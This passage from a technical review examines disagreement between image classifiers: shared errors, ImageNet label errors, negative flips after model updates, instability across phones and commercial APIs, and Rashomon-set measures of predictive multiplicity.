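| 13 ResNet-18 variants | 48.2% | 14.3% | 37.5% |
| 11 very different models | 46.0% | 11.5% | 42.5% |
| 66 ImageNet models | 27.8% | 4.7% | 67.5% |

The 13 variants averaged 69% accuracy. If all images were equally difficult and the variants made errors independently, all 13 would be right on fewer than 1% of the images and all 13 would be wrong on almost none.

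The groups depend on which models are compared. Adding a model can only move images out of the first two groups, which is one reason the shares are smaller for 66 models. The figures for the 11 models may also be slightly too high, because one passage in the paper allows one exception among them.

All positive and negative flips occur on the in-between images by definition, but wrong-to-wrong changes can also occur on images that all models get wrong.

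Meding and colleagues argue that images that all models get right or all get wrong make differences between models harder to see. On the full validation set, kappa between the standard ResNet-18 and its variants was about 0.7, and a new design lowered it no more than GPU variation did. After they removed those images, kappa fell sharply, in many cases almost to zero, and the differences between models were much clearer.

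Part of this effect is arithmetic. Suppose that two pairs of models have the variants' average accuracy, and that exactly one model is right on 10% of all images in the first pair and on 15% in the second. Their kappas are 0.77 and 0.65 on the full set, but 0.46 and 0.19 on the in-between images. The gap more than doubles, although each pair still differs on the same images. A kappa near zero is also weak evidence that two models learned independently if the test images were chosen because some of the compared models labeled them correctly and others didn't.

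People can often tell which images are hard for networks. Nine observers saw 149 pairs of images and picked the easier one 81% of the time. In each pair, all networks had labeled one image correctly and the other incorrectly. Eight observers then answered questions about 300 images. Average network accuracy was 64% on images with a clear main category and 37% on those without one. It was 61% when the objects appeared in a normal way and 34% when their position, size or viewpoint was very odd. None of these features fully explained why all networks got some images right, all got others wrong, and only some networks got the rest right.

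Difficulty also varies by subject. All models were right on about 60% of the bird photographs, but only about 20% of the photographs of tools, containers and similar objects.

### The order in which networks come to agree

Some images are easy for many networks from early in training. Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021), in *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, trained several networks on the same data and calculated their agreement after every epoch:

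$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{\text{images that all networks get right}}{\text{images that at least one network gets right}}$$

If 600 images are labeled correctly by all five networks and 800 by at least one, agreement is 600/800, or 75%. High accuracy guarantees some overlap. If each of the five networks is 90% accurate, their errors can cover at most 50% of the images, so all five must be right on at least half. At 80% accuracy or below, there may be no image that all five label correctly.

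On CIFAR-10, agreement was well above this minimum, especially in the early epochs, and also above the level expected from independent networks. Results were similar for four designs, from the small LeNet5 to the 121-layer DenseNet. These results support, with a stricter measure, the common learning order that Hacohen and colleagues found.

Hacohen and colleagues found no common order when the labels were random. Pliushch and colleagues did find one, though agreement grew more slowly. Random labels contain no information about the images, so a common order would have to come from the images themselves. Consistent with this, agreement correlated with simple image statistics such as the number of segments and the strength of edges. These correlations don't establish a cause, and they were measured on training images, so they don't directly show which test images will change label.

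*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) studies images that the networks had not trained on. It measures each image's prediction depth, the number of layers after which a network's final answer is effectively settled. Images with a greater depth in one run tend to have a greater depth in other runs and in networks of similar design. An image's average depth also sets upper and lower limits on how often networks classify it correctly.

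### Wrong labels and images with several valid labels

Some images may be hard because their recorded label is wrong or is only one of several valid answers. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the entire ImageNet validation set with trained annotators, who could consult model predictions:

| New annotation | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One valid label, the original one | 28,685 | 57.4% |
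| Several valid labels, including the original one | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One valid label, but not the original one | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several valid labels, but not the original one | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No object from any ImageNet class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The original label is wrong in the last three rows, which make up about 12% of the images. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites an earlier study that put the error rate at 5.83%, but that study's reviewers checked only images that an algorithm had flagged. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2020) notes that non-experts can't be expected to tell ImageNet's 24 terrier breeds apart, so annotators asked to confirm a breed are likely to accept a similar but wrong one.

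Estimates of how many images have several valid labels vary even more. Volkov and colleagues found 33.3%, compared with 11.0% to 21.6% in four earlier relabelling projects. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) gives about 16%, and cites another study that found 30.0% in a random sample of 1,000 images. These estimates depend heavily on the instructions to annotators. Volkov and colleagues first asked for every visible object, but the number of labels depended on how hard each annotator looked, so they then asked only for objects that stand out.

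Wrong test labels affect which changes count as positive flips, negative flips or wrong-to-wrong changes, but not the churn between two existing models. Wrong training labels can affect churn, because networks that fit them may apply them differently to new images, as in the earlier example of cats labelled "object".

When an image has several valid labels, networks don't choose among them at random. If they did, two runs would differ on at least half of these images. An estimated 33.3% of images have several valid labels, so this alone would produce churn of about 16.7%, more than the 15.2% that Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured from all causes. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) also report that on classes that often appear together, the best models were more accurate than an ideal model that picks a valid label at random. This fits the earlier evidence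 that supervised networks learn ImageNet's labelling patterns.

### How much churn is a choice between acceptable answers?

None of these relabelling studies separates churn between two valid labels from churn that involves a wrong label. The closest figures measure the errors of single models or disagreement among people.

*When does dough become a bagel?* examined the mistakes that strong models still made on ImageNet. According to *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), nearly half of these mistakes were valid alternative labels, while human reviewers could readily identify about 40% as errors. The share of churn that involves valid alternatives could be quite different, because an image adds nothing to churn when both models choose the same alternative.

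Singh and Pakrashi compared their eight networks with the roughly 50 people who had labelled each CIFAR-10 test image:

| | All networks agree | Networks disagree | Share with network disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All people agree | 3,310 | 255 | 7% |
| People disagree | 5,044 | 1,391 | 22% |

Networks were three times as likely to disagree on images that divided people as on other images. The pattern was similar on FER+, a set of faces labelled by emotion, where networks disagreed on 54% of the images that divided people and 19% of the rest.

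On CIFAR-10, people disagreed about 85% of the images that the networks disagreed about. If a second label is defensible only when at least one person chose it, then at most 85% of the networks' disagreements can have been between defensible labels. The true share is probably much lower, because one careless click among 50 counts as human disagreement. On half of all the test images, people disagreed but all eight networks gave the same label, so human disagreement is also a poor predictor of network disagreement.

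Meding and colleagues concluded that ambiguity is not the main cause of their in-between images. At least one of five human raters had disagreed with the others on 9% of the in-between images, compared with 8.8% of all images. But the raters had seen only images that an algorithm flagged as possible errors, so the figures exclude other ambiguous images. In a separate experiment, four observers gave the same answer on 513 of 607 in-between images (85%), but there is no comparable figure for the other groups.

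Volkov and colleagues have published their ImageNet annotations, so researchers could now take two models trained with the same recipe, find the images the models label differently, and directly count those for which both labels are valid.

### Predicting disagreement from one model

Measuring disagreement normally requires running at least two models. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict disagreement from one model, but in the networks' representations (their features) rather than their labels.

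Representations from different models aren't directly comparable, so Ma and colleagues compared neighbourhoods instead:

1. For each image, find the 50 ImageNet training images with the most similar representations in a chosen model, called the anchor.
2. Find the 50 nearest images in each of the other models.
3. Calculate the share of the anchor's neighbours that each other model also has, and average these shares.
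4. Train a small network to predict this average from the anchor's representation alone.

If CLIP is the anchor and shares 20 of its 50 neighbours with one model and 10 with another, the agreement score is (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3.

The correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.71 to 0.75 when CLIP, DINOv2 and a supervised vision transformer each served as the anchor, so the predictions accounted for half or slightly more of the variation between images. Some of this correlation may reflect the anchor's own peculiarities, because its neighbours are part of the score. When Ma and colleagues used CLIP to predict agreement among three other models, the correlation fell to 0.58, and the predictions accounted for about a third of the variation. Without retraining, the original predictor had correlations of 0.41 to 0.66 on nine other datasets and 0.39 on ImageNet images with heavy noise.

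Two models can have a low agreement score on an image and still give it the same label. For example, a photograph of a beagle could have entirely different neighbours in each model, all of them beagles, and both models could label it correctly. The predicted disagreement also correlated only weakly with the errors of a classifier fitted to CLIP's representations, with an average rank correlation of 0.21 across the nine datasets. The models also differed in design and training, so the results don't show whether the method could predict changes between two runs of the same recipe.

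Some evidence suggests that representations and labels change on the same images in such runs. In *Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023), Kolling, Speicher and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their starting weights. They gave each test image a higher score the more closely its similarities to all the other images matched across the two networks. Most images scored high, but an average of 710 out of 10,000 scored below 0.85. The networks disagreed most often about the labels of low-scoring images, most of which were misclassified. Unlike the predictor of Ma and colleagues, this score requires both networks.

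## Disagreement in deployed systems: model updates and different devices

A more accurate image classifier almost always makes some mistakes that the one it replaced didn't. On ImageNet, these mistakes, called negative flips, usually affect fewer than 5% of the images, but even a very large gain in accuracy doesn't eliminate them. Even without an update, a network may label the same object differently depending on which phone took the photograph.

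### How a better model can cause trouble

People and software adapt to the mistakes of the model they use. Yan and colleagues give the example of a program that manages a photo collection. If an update makes new mistakes on old photos, the program seems worse to users, even if the new model makes fewer mistakes overall. Software engineers call this a regression. Yan and colleagues say developers seldom update deployed models because of the risk of regressions.

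In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used a game to measure the effect on people. Players decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16, so a player who always accepted would break even. Players could also ignore the advice and have the answer computed, for no gain or loss. To earn money, they had to learn when the AI was wrong, for example on blue squares.

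Halfway through the 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For one group of players, the update only removed errors, so the AI might now fail only on small blue squares, for example. This group's results improved. For another group, the update also introduced errors on objects that the AI used to get right. These players did worse than players whose AI stayed at 80%, because they had to relearn when to trust it. However, the AI's errors followed a simple rule. A real image classifier's errors are harder to learn, so an update may harm its users less.

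Software that uses a model's predictions can't adjust to an updated model unless someone rewrites it. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) simulates a company that checks receipts for fake names such as "Nlke", spelled with a lower-case L in place of the i. A network reads the characters, and a separate program compares the result with a list of known fakes. The first version of the network learned from 4,960 clean images. The second learned from 24,800, with 25% label noise between characters that look alike, such as the letter o and the digit 0.

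The second version was 77% accurate, up from 64% for the first. But it misread about 11% of the characters that the first version had read correctly, or 7% of the test set. Accuracy fell from 89% to 10% on the digit 0 and from 77% to 17% on the lower-case L. The program catches a fake name only if the network reads every character correctly. If errors on different characters are independent, the chance of missing "Nlke" rose from 55% to 86%. Srivastava and colleagues added the label noise on purpose. They note that an update can still be worthwhile if the inputs it newly misreads are rare in practice.

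Having a person check every low-confidence label wouldn't catch every negative flip. In *ELODI*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022) report that negative flips include confident mistakes as well as borderline cases. Yan and colleagues found that images with negative flips had relatively high uncertainty, but not high enough to separate them clearly from other images.

Updates can also weaken security. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024), Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues replaced image classifiers with versions that resisted deliberately altered images better overall. For some photographs, however, an attacker could fool the new version but not the old one.

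### Negative flips as the accuracy gap widens

Yan and colleagues paired publicly available ImageNet networks as old and new models. Every pair had negative flips, which are images that the old model classified correctly and the new model misclassified. In some pairs, the negative flip rate was about as large as the change in accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, a network from 2012, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 caused negative flips on about 3% of the 50,000 validation images, or about 1,500 images.

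They also trained several networks themselves. In the table below, the old model is always a ResNet-18. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's error rates and negative flips.

| New model | Accuracy gap (points) | Negative flips | Positive flips | Correctness disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-18 | 0.0 | 6.4% | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.4 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 14.2% |
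| DenseNet-161 | 7.4 | 4.0% | 11.4% | 15.4% |
| ResNet-50 (old model trained on half the data) | 11.5 | 3.6% | 15.1% | 18.7% |

As the gap widens, negative flips become rarer, but the two models disagree more often about which images they get right. With $P$ for positive flips, $N$ for negative flips and $g = P - N$ for the accuracy gap,

$$\text{Correctness disagreement} = P + N = g + 2N$$

Correctness disagreement rises whenever the gap grows by more than twice the fall in negative flips. From the first row to the second, the gap grows by 4.4 points and negative flips fall by 1.5, so correctness disagreement rises by about 1.4 points.

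Churn also includes wrong-to-wrong changes, which Yan and colleagues don't report. In the earlier ImageNet runs, two networks that were both wrong chose different labels about a third of the time. At that rate, churn would be about 21% in the first row, 22% in the third and 25% in the fourth. The first estimate is close to the 20.7% that Summers and Dinneen measured between ResNet-18 runs. Churn can rise while negative flips fall because most of the additional changes are corrections.

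Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, studied a much larger set of pairs, drawn from the 66 ImageNet models in the 2019 comparison. For each pair, they measured the dominance probability, the chance that the less accurate model classifies an image correctly and the more accurate one does not. This is the negative flip rate for replacing the weaker model with the stronger one. It was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of them, and it fell as the accuracy gap grew. If the two models' errors were independent, replacing a 60% accurate model with a 70% accurate one would give a negative flip rate of 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%.

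In Yan and colleagues' experiments, the relative negative flip rate also falls, from 30.5% in the first row of the table to 23.1% in the last. This rate corrects for the new model's higher accuracy, so a stronger network keeps more of the old network's correct answers than its accuracy alone would imply.

The 9% maximum applies only to those 66 models. The ResNet-50 and the zero-shot ALIGN model from the earlier comparison differ in accuracy by one point, but on 23% of the images one is right and the other is wrong. By the formula above, their dominance probability is (23 − 1) / 2 = 11%. A company that replaces a conventional classifier with a model trained on captions could therefore see more negative flips than it would expect from the 2020 figures.

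The rate of negative flips also depends on the kind of update. When Yan and colleagues doubled the number of training images per class, the new network had 4.0% negative flips. When they instead increased the number of classes from 500 to 1,000, the new network had 8.1% negative flips on images of the original 500 classes. Accuracy on those classes also fell by about four points, probably because the network could now confuse them with the 500 new ones.

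Newer measurements show the same problem. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), Ricci, Biondi and colleagues added classes to a ResNet-18 ImageNet classifier. Error on the old classes rose from 25.55% to 28.40%, with 9.15% negative flips. In another set of updates, error on the old classes fell to 22.32%, but 6.14% of the images were still negative flips. Both results are for ordinary training, without the paper's proposed methods for preventing flips. Language models also have negative flips, and *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examines whether developers can predict them.

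### One network, five phones

Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, tested the same network on photographs taken by different phones. They mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a room with light-blocking curtains. Each phone photographed the same 1,537 on-screen pictures of water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks. MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, labelled the photographs, and the researchers checked its labels by hand.

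Accuracy was similar for all five phones, between 59% and 64%. But for 14% to 17% of the pictures, the network was right on at least one phone's photograph and wrong on another's. Cidon and colleagues call this share instability. Like correctness disagreement between two models, it doesn't count pictures that the network labelled wrongly on every phone, even if the wrong labels differed. Adding phones to the comparison can never lower instability, so it isn't directly comparable with churn between two networks. The five-point accuracy gap also means that at least 5% of the pictures must be unstable.

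In further experiments, Cidon and colleagues varied one step at a time. For the compression and processing tests, they started from raw photographs taken with an iPhone and a Samsung phone.

| What varied | Versions compared | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality | 3 | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF) | 4 | 53.9–55.2% | 9.66% |
| Image processing (Photoshop or ImageMagick) | 2 | 50.0% and 54.8% | 14.11% |
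| Processor and operating system | 5 phones | – | 0.64% |

Image processing had the largest effect, although the experiment compared only two versions. Every phone has a processor that turns the sensor's raw data into a picture, for example by correcting colours and reducing noise. Cidon and colleagues couldn't fully access these processors, so they used two programs as substitutes. These programs may differ from each other more or less than the processors in real phones do.

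Standardising these steps seems to remove only a small part of the problem. When the same software converted raw images from the iPhone and the Samsung phone, instability fell by only 11.5% on average. The "raw" files may still have contained some of the phones' own processing, but differences between lenses and sensors could also play a part. Repeated photographs from the same phone can also get different labels, although instability was much lower than between phones. In one pair, taken about a second apart without anyone touching the phone, the network labelled a water bottle correctly in one photograph and called it a "bubble" in the other.

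The phones' processors and operating systems had almost no effect. When five other phones ran the network on identical image files, the instability was 0.64%. It came from differences in how the phones decoded JPEG files, and it disappeared when the researchers used PNG files. The high churn from GPU arithmetic described earlier arises during training. A finished network processes each image only once, so a rounding difference has little chance to grow.

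Recent studies of other kinds of models partly support this. In *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), moving text classifiers between a GPU and an ordinary processor changed none of the labels in 128 comparisons for each of two model families. But *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) reports that language models gave some different answers on a Mac and on a small onboard computer, even with the same model file, and that the differences reappeared every time the researchers repeated the questions. The software that runs a network can also matter. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) found lower agreement for networks that locate objects in images when software had compiled them to run faster. The main causes were the software's partial support for some operations and the handling of ties.

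Cidon and colleagues tested only one small network on five kinds of object, but *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) still cites their 14% to 17% figure in a discussion of industrial cameras. Studies that compare phones only by accuracy can't update this figure. For example, *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) compared two phones on 13 classes of waste. Accuracy differed between the phones by at most 3.6 points in 11 of the classes, but instability could have been much larger.

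### Commercial services over time

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others offer image recognition as an online service. A customer's program sends a picture and receives labels with confidence scores. The provider can replace the underlying model at any time, and researchers have measured the resulting changes by sending the same pictures again after weeks or years.

Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019), in *Losing Confidence in Quality*, sent images to the three companies' services about every eight days, in two periods between April 2018 and March 2019. Most top labels stayed the same, but one service, unnamed in the paper, changed its top label for 16.19% of 1,650 personal photos and for 5.85% of 5,000 images from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. The documentation did not clearly warn customers about such changes. Cummaudo and colleagues recommended that providers let customers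 keep using a fixed version.

When such a service changes an image's label, the old and new labels can both be correct. *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!* (2020) describes labels that become broader or narrower, or that move from the main subject to the colour or the scene. But if a service replaces "dog" with "border collie", a program that searches for the word "dog" will no longer find the picture.

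Two later studies used test sets with known answers. In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) measured the accuracy of 36 service and dataset pairs in spring 2020 and again in spring 2021. The tasks were speech recognition, judging the sentiment of texts and recognising emotions in faces. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of the 36 pairs, and fell in some of them.

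The same research group then published *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022), a larger dataset with about 1.76 million outputs from 2020 to 2022. It includes a clear example of churn without an accuracy gap. On RAFDB, a set of 15,339 faces, Microsoft's service was 71.7% accurate in all three years, but an average of about 3% of its labels differed between any two years. If a single update caused all the changes, only two of the three pairs of years would include it, so the update would have changed about 4% of the labels.

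Services that list all the objects in a picture changed much more over the period than most emotion-recognition services, which changed very little. On COCO, the Everypixel service gave the same output in 2022 as in 2020 for fewer than 30% of the images, and its accuracy fell by more than 20 points. That percentage isn't comparable with the share of images whose label stays the same in a single-label classifier, because adding one correct label to a list of five counts as a change. Updates can also improve accuracy on one dataset and reduce it on another. Google's service became 1% less accurate on the PASCAL images and 3.7% more accurate on the MIR images.

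Confidence scores can change even when labels don't. The *HAPI* paper gives the example of a program that accepts answers with more than 90% confidence and sends the rest to a human expert. If an update lowers every score by ten percentage points, the expert gets far more work, although churn is zero.

These measurements end in 2022, so they are weak evidence of how often today's services change. Newer experiments, such as those of Ricci and colleagues, compare models the researchers trained themselves, which makes the cause of the flips much clearer but doesn't show what providers do.

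### What outside observers can't see

Customers see only a service's outputs, so they can't tell why a label changed. The provider may have trained a new network, renamed a class, raised a confidence threshold or changed how it resizes pictures. Customers also can't separate the effect of a deliberate improvement from the churn that retraining with a new seed would have caused anyway. If they test the service infrequently, they can miss an update that the provider soon reversed.

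Customers' own pictures often lack true labels too. Churn is still measurable without them, but it shows only the most that accuracy could have changed, not whether it rose or fell. If each of the personal photos in the 2018–2019 study had one correct label, then with 16.19% churn, accuracy could have risen or fallen by up to 16.19 points, or stayed the same. Public test sets have labels, but a service may behave differently on a customer's pictures.

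Repeated testing also costs money. At Google's price of $15 per 10,000 images, labelling the 123,287 COCO images once costs about $185. To reduce the number of paid queries, Chen, Cai and colleagues divide a labelled dataset by true class and estimated difficulty, then send the service more images from the groups on which its answers vary most. Their method needed up to 90% fewer queries than random sampling to estimate changes in the confusion matrix, a table of how often the service gives each label to images of each class.

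A confusion matrix shows more than overall accuracy does, but it can still miss churn because, like class-level error divergence, it doesn't compare two models' errors image by image.

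## Searching among equally accurate models for different answers

For 44% of the people in a set of US criminal records, some linear model predicts rearrest differently from the best linear model while being at most one percentage point less accurate. That model can be a different one for each person, so the figure doesn't mean that retraining would change 44% of the predictions.

Retraining experiments measure how much disagreement a training recipe typically produces. In the studies in this section, researchers instead set an accuracy tolerance and search within it for models that disagree as much as possible. The search can be exact for simple models on tabular data, but only approximate for image networks. Most of the evidence on images still comes from training with many random seeds.

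### Ambiguity and discrepancy

The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind whose accuracy or loss is within a small tolerance of a reference model's. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, introduced two measures of disagreement within this set. Let $h_0$ be the baseline, the model a developer would normally deploy, and let $\mathcal{R}$ be the Rashomon set around it. Then

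$$\text{Discrepancy} = \max_{h \in \mathcal{R}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)\right]$$

$$\text{Ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in \mathcal{R}} \mathbf{1}\left[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)\right]$$

The formulas for discrepancy and ambiguity differ only in where the maximum appears. Discrepancy is the highest churn that a single replacement model could cause, while ambiguity allows a different replacement model for each input.

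Suppose three models classify ten images:

| Images | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | wrong | right | right |
| 4–6 | right | wrong | right |
| 7–9 | right | right | wrong |
| 10 | right | right | right |

Each model is 70% accurate, and any two of them differ on six of the ten images, so every pairwise churn is 60%. With A as the baseline, discrepancy is also 60%, but ambiguity is 90%, because at least one of B and C labels nine of the images differently from A.

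With three models, ambiguity can be at most one and a half times the largest pairwise churn, because every image on which the models disagree counts towards the churn of at least two of the three pairs. With more models, ambiguity can exceed pairwise churn by much more. Fifty models that are each 98% accurate and have no errors in common would have a churn of 4% between any two, but an ambiguity of 100%.

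Discrepancy can't exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus the tolerance, which restates the earlier upper limit on churn. Ambiguity has no such limit. It never falls as models are added to a set, so ambiguities from sets of different sizes aren't comparable. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) interprets ambiguity in practical terms as the share of cases a system would decline to answer if it declined whenever a competing model disagreed.

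### An exact search through criminal records

The 44% comes from 5,380 records that the news organisation ProPublica published, with 18 features per person. For each person, Marx and colleagues found the most accurate linear model that gave that person the opposite label from the baseline. If the model's error was within one percentage point of the baseline's, the person counted towards ambiguity. A second search found the model within that margin whose labels differed most from the baseline's. They also tried an easier method, fitting 1,100 linear models in the ordinary way with different settings.

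| Method | Discrepancy | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 17% | 44% |
| 1,100 ordinary fits | 7% | 10% |

The ordinary fits missed more than three quarters of the ambiguity. Retraining with new seeds could miss all of it, because simple models fitted with a standard solver tend to have a single solution, as Miller and Blume (2026) note in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*.

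These figures are for the data used to fit the models, but the models also disagreed on held-out records. There, the most discrepant model's predictions differed from the baseline's for 15.1% of people, and its error was 34.5%, compared with 33.4% for the baseline.

Across eight criminal-justice datasets, ambiguity at the same tolerance ranged from 4% to 53%. The baseline models misclassified 31% to 38% of people, so the maximum possible discrepancy was far higher than for most image classifiers. For an image classifier with 5% error, for example, discrepancy could be at most 11% at a one-point tolerance.

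Allowing larger differences in performance also raises the disagreement figures. Renard, Laugel and Detyniecki (2021), in *Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers*, pooled classifiers whose performance differed by less than 5%. On their datasets, none of which contained images, the classifiers disagreed on 10.6% to 28.8% of cases.

### Approximating the search for neural networks

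An image network has millions of weights, so nobody can examine its whole Rashomon set. Researchers collect some of its members instead, in one of four ways:

- **Retraining:** They train the network with many seeds and keep the runs within the tolerance. This misses accurate networks that the recipe rarely or never reaches.
- **Weight perturbation:** They take a finished network and adjust its weights to push one input's scores towards another class, while keeping the overall loss within the tolerance. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, developed this method. Because it starts from one network, it may miss very different solutions.
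- **Dropout:** They randomly switch off or rescale small parts of a finished network and keep the altered copies that are still accurate enough. These copies also stay close to the original.
- **Refitting the last layer:** They freeze the rest of the network and look for alternative weights in the last layer only. This misses every model that computes different features.

Any such collection is only part of the full set, so it can only underestimate the full set's ambiguity and discrepancy.

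*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) compares the first three methods on six tables of financial and medical data, using small networks. Weight perturbation found the most disagreement, but on the four tables where all three were timed, it took 20 to 39 times as long per model as retraining. Dropout was 29 to 306 times faster than retraining and usually found more disagreement at the same loss. On two tables, dropout found a lot of ambiguity and retraining found almost none.

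That ranking may not apply to large image networks. The same paper warns that dropout can find less disagreement than retraining when there are very many possible models, and suggests retraining a few networks and then applying dropout to each. Its main image example is detecting people in photographs. Altered copies of one detector had average precision within 0.5% of the original's, but drew different boxes around people, with different levels of confidence.

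Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, used the fourth method on photographs of birds, cars and dogs. With the other layers frozen, the loss is convex in the last layer's weights $w$. If $w^*$ are the best weights, $\ell$ is the loss, $H$ is its curvature at $w^*$ and $\theta$ is the highest loss allowed, the set is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^\top H\,(w - w^*) \;\leq\; \theta - \ell(w^*)$$

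This is an ellipsoid, which the researchers could compute in under 20 minutes. They wanted to let experts remove unwanted features from a classifier without retraining it, rather than to count changed labels.

Apicella and colleagues found an ambiguity of about 50% on CIFAR-10 by retraining networks, which were about 86% accurate on average. If churn between two of these networks was close to their error rate, as in several earlier CIFAR-10 experiments, ambiguity was three to four times the typical churn. Ambiguity levelled off as the tolerance widened, so a fairly small group of networks already accounted for most of the disputed images.

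Apicella and colleagues also found that a larger Rashomon set doesn't necessarily contain more disagreement. In their tabular datasets, varying the example order or the dropout put more networks within the tolerance than varying the starting weights did, but those networks agreed with each other more. The number of near-equal models is therefore a poor measure of how much their labels differ.

### Does the set predict churn after an update?

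If the same inputs are unstable in both cases, a developer could use today's Rashomon set to predict which labels the next update will change. Watson-Daniels and colleagues tested this on three tabular datasets, covering income, credit and mortgages, rather than on images. They collected near-equal versions of a first model and flagged every test case where these versions disagreed. They then compared the first model with an updated one trained on more data. The training data doubled in a large update and grew from 95% of the dataset to all of it in a small one.

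| Dataset | Cases flagged | Churn, large update | Changed cases already flagged | Churn, small update | Changed cases already flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 4.7% | 5.8% | 58% | 2.8% | 73% |
| Credit | 5.3% | 5.0% | 47% | 2.9% | 85% |
| HMDA (mortgages) | 2.1% | 4.2% | 68% | 0.7% | 78% |

For the small update on the income data, the flagged 4.7% of cases contained 73% of the changes, about 16 times as many as a random 4.7% would. But large updates changed many labels that no similarly accurate version of the old model had labeled differently. The mortgage figures are inconsistent, because the 68% of churn said to be in the flagged cases would be 2.9% of all cases, and only 2.1% were flagged. The two results may come from different runs.

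A network designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs had higher ambiguity, between 10% and 14%. For this network, the flags caught 81% to 91% of the changes after small updates, partly because there were more flags.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues also prove that replacing the first model with another random run of the same training recipe doesn't lower the expected churn. Nobody appears to have used image classifiers to repeat the comparison of flagged and changed cases.

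### Fifty networks for one patient

Medical studies show how this disagreement can affect an individual patient. Zech, Forde and Littman (2019), in *Individual predictions matter*, trained a network 50 times to recognise 14 findings on chest X-rays. Each run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same images in a different order.

For one patient's X-ray, the predicted risk of pneumonia ranged from the 48th to the 95th percentile of all pneumonia predictions, depending on the network. Across 22,433 test X-rays and all findings, the highest and lowest predictions for the same X-ray were 43 percentile points apart on average. Yet the networks' AUROC for pneumonia averaged 0.760 and varied by only 0.023, leaving out the highest and lowest runs.

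However, percentiles can make small differences look large. The average predicted probability of pneumonia was only 1.2%, with a typical standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points between runs. The highest prediction was still typically about 6.5 times the lowest, but those are the extremes among 50 runs, so two randomly chosen networks would usually differ less.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured how often the diagnosis itself changed. They fine-tuned 50 networks for each of 20 combinations of network design and medical image collection, varying only the starting weights of the last layer. They counted an image as unstable if even one of the 50 networks disagreed with the others. With one design, 1.2% of blood-cell images were unstable; with another, 50% of breast ultrasounds were. The networks were about 99% accurate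 on the blood cells and 88% on the ultrasounds.

The ultrasound result is imprecise because the test set had only 156 images. The result also raises doubts about the phrase "equally valid". With one design, accuracy on the ultrasounds differed by up to 16 percentage points between runs, but even this gap was not significant under the study's main criterion because the test set was so small.

McNemar's test, which compares networks image by image, gave a different result on a larger set of 8,825 abdominal CT images. With one design, only 12% of the other networks were statistically indistinguishable from the best one. That comparison exaggerates the differences, because the best of 50 runs is ahead partly by luck. By contrast, 67% were statistically indistinguishable from the first run.

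Both studies emphasise the range across many networks. Miller and Blume propose a measure closer to ordinary churn. For each patient, it gives the share of pairs of runs that lead to different decisions. If 80 of 100 runs recommend treatment, 80 × 20 = 1,600 of the 4,950 pairs differ, or 32%. If 99 runs recommend it, 2% differ. Under ambiguity, both patients count as equally unstable, although the second would almost always get the same recommendation.

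Miller and Blume tested this on simulated data and on records of heart-attack patients, again tables rather than images. Changing only a neural network's random seed changed individual risk estimates about as much as drawing a new training sample did. A wide range in a patient's estimates didn't always change the decision, because the whole range could lie on one side of the treatment threshold.

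### Is a label that depends on the seed arbitrary?

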